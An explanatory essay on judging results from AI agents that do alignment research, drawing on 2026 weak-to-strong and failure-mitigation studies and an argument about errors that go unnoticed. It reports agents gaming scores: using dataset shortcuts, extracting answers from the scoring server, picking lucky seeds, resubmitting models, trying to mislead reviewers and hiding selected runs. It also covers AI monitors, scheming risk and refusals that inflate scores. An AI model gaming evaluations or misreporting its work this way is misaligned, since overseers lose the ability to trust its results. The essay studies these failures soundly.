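Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, even when nobody can check everything the systems do. Its products include training methods that make a model more honest and tests that reveal when a model is hiding something.

In most fields, a false positive wastes time and money, but in alignment research it can lead a company to trust an unsafe model or remove a working safeguard. Missing a real effect usually only causes a delay, so an overseer should demand more evidence for a finding that would relax a precaution than for one that would add a precaution.

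Anthropic published two studies, in April and August 2026, in which agents did alignment research and scored far above human researchers. An overseer has to decide how much of each result to believe.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to perform better than the weak one.

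In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher model had 0.5 billion weights, and the student had 4 billion.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

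The ceiling is the score that the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones, so the comparison does not show what two people could have invented in the same time.

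The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's guesses from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

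The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The claim in The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production" is a little too strong. The researchers tried only one method, with one simple way of reading the model's preferences, and the test could have missed a small gain.

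It's also unclear whether the production test used the winning method. Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues describe a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, not 0.97. An overseer should find out which method was tested before treating the production result as evidence about the headline figure.

### Dataset shortcuts

The agents did not have the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues found that agents raised their scores in several ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher.

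In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher and mark that answer correct. In coding, an agent grouped the solutions by the AI model that wrote them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Agents also ran the code to see whether it worked.

These shortcuts produce artefacts, so neither a small p-value nor a larger sample would expose them, and a test on different questions may not either. The methods that used shortcuts also worked on harder mathematics and coding problems that the researchers had held out. The most common answer is presumably a good guess for hard problems too.

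The researchers developed methods on the chat task because it seemed harder to cheat on, but agents found a way to extract its answers from the server. For each of the five questions it was least sure about, an agent changed only that prediction and checked whether the PGR went up. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them, but an overseer can't assume they found every one.

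### The best of 20 equally good scores

Some agents also picked favourable random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

Suppose 20 models are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, in the usual bell-shaped pattern. Any one score has a 96.6% chance of being less than 1.82 standard deviations above the true value. The chance that all 20 are below that line is

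0.966^20 ≈ 0.50

The best score is too high by 1.87 standard deviations on average, and by more than 1.82 half the time. The excess grows slowly as the number of scores rises.

| Equally good models | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Picking the best of 20 raises the PGR more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If luck typically moves the student's score by 1 percentage point, the increase is about 0.09 with a 20-point gap and 0.37 with a 5-point gap.

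Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Luck would have to move a typical PGR by about 0.23 for the best of 1,000 equally good models to score 0.74 too high, which would make the measure nearly useless. Repeated selection is harder to rule out, because each generation can inherit answers that happen to suit the test questions. The agents had developed the method on a different task, so its success on mathematics is better evidence than the 0.97.

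Using many seeds is not always cherry-picking. One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 models and combined their predictions. Combining them reduces noise because it uses every seed instead of selecting the luckiest one.

### A stronger design for ten alignment failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, and jailbreaks, in which a user words a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They had to finalize a description of each method before training, and each method got about 30 minutes on one processor.

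The score combined results from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the root (the cube root for three benchmarks). If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on any one benchmark scores zero. This makes it hard to win with a shortcut that works on only one dataset.

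A separate evaluator scored the agents' work. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and received only overall scores, so they could no longer extract an answer by changing one prediction. The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured).

The researchers also kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, that would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

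The behavioural audits differed more from the benchmarks. In each, an AI auditor invents a situation, talks to the model and tries to provoke the fault, and an AI judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so the audit was a less biased test of that method than the benchmark was.

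The audits also show how much a benchmark can exaggerate an improvement. Against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, the winning method closed 79% of the gap on the benchmarks, and its audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but its audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the 82% does not mean that the model became 82% more honest.

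A higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit either. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks, or the small models, may have reached their limit. Luck in the benchmark scores could also have contributed, but four audited methods for each of two faults are too few to separate these explanations.

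### The comparison with 28 researchers

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

For deception, Anthropic compares the winning methods from several agent searches, which closed 85% of the gap on average, with every idea that people submitted, which closed 20% on average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

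The people also never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, and 14.5 hours for jailbreaks. Much of their advantage therefore probably came from being able to try again. Their final score was the best of roughly 150. Choosing the highest score adds about 2.6 standard deviations by luck if the methods are equally good, and less if they are not.

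Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They conclude only that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. The comparison supports this conclusion, particularly because an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

### Cheating, and the luck that remains

An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and the researchers excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

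The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If the monitor caught half of all cheating, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but this may not be true of future models. As with any log audit, the overseer can plant known cases and count how many the monitor finds.

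Excluding resubmissions doesn't remove the luck in choosing the best of about 150 honest attempts. Other weaknesses from April remain, at least partly.

| Weakness in April | What the August design changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could extract test answers | They submitted models and saw only overall scores | Agents still saw their scores on the main benchmarks after every attempt |
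| A method could exploit one dataset | It had to improve several benchmarks, then pass a hidden one | All the benchmarks may share a flaw |
| Agents picked lucky seeds | A monitor looked for resubmissions and seed-picking | The winner is still the best of about 150 noisy scores |
| Two people provided the human baseline | 28 people proposed ideas | They could not test or revise them |
| The production test found no clear gain | Researchers tested larger models and an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 | The Opus test used the same kind of audit to choose the method and to measure it |

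In the Opus test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April production result. But the agent was trying to improve its audit score, so the audit could not be an independent check.

### When a benchmark measures the wrong thing

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, it closed −12%, meaning it made the model slightly worse. Three similar teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods had almost no effect on the others, on average.

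Some methods also raised the score by making the model refuse more. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 points out of 100, but the evaluator rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed got 22. Without a separate check for refusals, the study would have reported more than twice the improvement for a less useful model.

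A check can miss the harm it is meant to catch. The agents' methods had to preserve general ability on three tests, but the evaluator rejected a method only if a score dropped by a statistically significant amount. The instruction-following test had 200 questions, so a method could lose up to about 11 points and still pass. The winning methods scored lower on this test for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points.

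None of the ten drops was significant alone, but together they are hard to dismiss. Ten drops out of ten would happen by luck about once in 1,000 attempts, the same odds as for the ten gains on the hidden benchmarks. The results are not fully independent, because several faults shared a model and all of them shared the test questions. Still, an overseer who believes the gains should also believe that the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

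Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a version of the report with a narrower title, says that they "largely" preserved capability, which is closer to the data.

Audits can also miss rare faults. If a model deceives people in one conversation in 10,000, an audit of 100 conversations will miss it 99% of the time. The overseer would need to audit about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the deception at least once, and would also have to know what to look for.

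### Claims that no benchmark can grade

A benchmark can test whether a method reduces false answers on a given set of questions, but not whether a model is honest, because honesty also covers situations nobody has tested and lies nobody has recognised. It also can't test whether a way of supervising today's models will work on much stronger future models.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing but false conclusions about such claims without trying to deceive anyone. In its example, agents help estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The company releases the model if the estimate is low enough.

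The argument has three steps. First, researchers can't measure the important property directly, because they would have to put the model where it could do serious harm and see what it did. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant the results are. Second, experts are often wrong about such questions and can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. If they train agents by approving answers that look right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Third, the usual way of discovering errors comes too late. In physics, a wrong theory eventually fails an experiment, but a wrong safety assessment may fail only after the company has released the model.

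Errors can also arise when every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a model is not scheming but share an assumption. Suppose an overseer initially puts the chance of scheming at 20%, and each paper has a Bayes factor of 3 against scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then at least 10% of 20%, or 2%, which is nearly 5,000 times higher. More papers with the same assumption would not bring it below 2%.

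Bowkis and colleagues agree that people make these mistakes too, but expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer from the name what the researchers want to know. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, copies of one model share its blind spots, and future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

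These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't measure its size. The cited errors in current models, such as false proofs and attempts to cheat on impossible coding tasks, are ones that somebody caught. Agents could also help people find errors, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. But when a decision could be hard to reverse, an overseer shouldn't need proof that undetected errors are common before taking precautions.

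### Can progress on gradable problems help?

Wen and colleagues chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because they hope a solution will help with tasks that people can't grade reliably. If agents found a general way for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, researchers could use it to train better agents for those tasks. Anthropic gives the example of judging how well a model plans a research project.

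Bowkis and colleagues point out that to know whether a skill has carried over from gradable tasks to ungradable ones, somebody has to judge performance on the ungradable ones, which is the original problem. The April results give some reason for caution. One method improved performance in mathematics but harmed it in coding, and in that case the researchers could see the failure because coding tasks have right answers.

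People could also divide a hard question into smaller ones that they can judge, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods could help, but some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine answers whose errors are related, as in the example of the ten papers.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it. An overseer who can't grade an agent's conclusion can still examine the agent's record on questions with known answers. For this test, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the agent's training data ended, or questions that experts can grade but the agent's supervisors cannot. They also propose having one team hide errors in papers while another looks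 for them.

Such tests would at least reveal supervisors who miss most of the errors, though real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

### A checklist for one claim

Suppose an agent reports that its new training method makes a small language model honest, and that the company can therefore stop monitoring the model's answers. The agent tested 1,000 answers from the old version and 1,000 from the new one, and the share of lies fell from 20% to 15% (p = 0.003). All the figures in this example are invented.

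| Check | What the overseer finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| List the open choices | The agent scored 20 saved copies of the new model on the test and reported the best | If none of the 20 were better than the old model, the best would still show about 2.4 points fewer lies. The result is exploratory |
| Do placebo runs | The agent reports an improvement in 12 of 40 comparisons between models that differ only in their seeds | With a 30% false-positive rate and 90% power, a significant result is only three times as likely if the method works |
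| Vary the request | Hopeful, neutral and sceptical requests lead to positive verdicts in 11, 10 and 10 of 20 runs | The wording has no large effect |
| Freeze a plan | No plan existed before the agent saw the results | The overseer fixes one copy of the model, one judge and one test |
| Test on new data | With 4,000 new answers from each version, lies fall from 20% to 17% (p < 0.001) | Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is smaller than the agent reported |
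| Compare the report with the log | Every number comes from the right run, but the report omits the other 19 copies | The agent has to disclose them |
| Replicate | Another company's model repeats the training and finds a fall of 2.8 points. On a model ten times larger, the fall is 0.3 points, within the noise | The claim covers only the small model |
| Test a rival explanation | The judge counts evasive answers as "not lying". These rose from 10% to 12.5%, so honest answers rose only from 70% to 70.5% | Most of the improvement came from evasion |
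| Separate the ungradable part | No test covers lies that the judge can't recognise, or situations unlike those in the test | The evidence can't justify ending the monitoring |

If the agent had also claimed to have found an "honesty feature" inside the model, the overseer would add a comparison with random networks.

The overseer can accept that the method reduces lies by about 3 percentage points on this model, mainly by making it avoid more questions. The report's title and summary should include both findings. The agent can try again with a score that counts evasive answers as failures, and the company should keep monitoring the model in the meantime.
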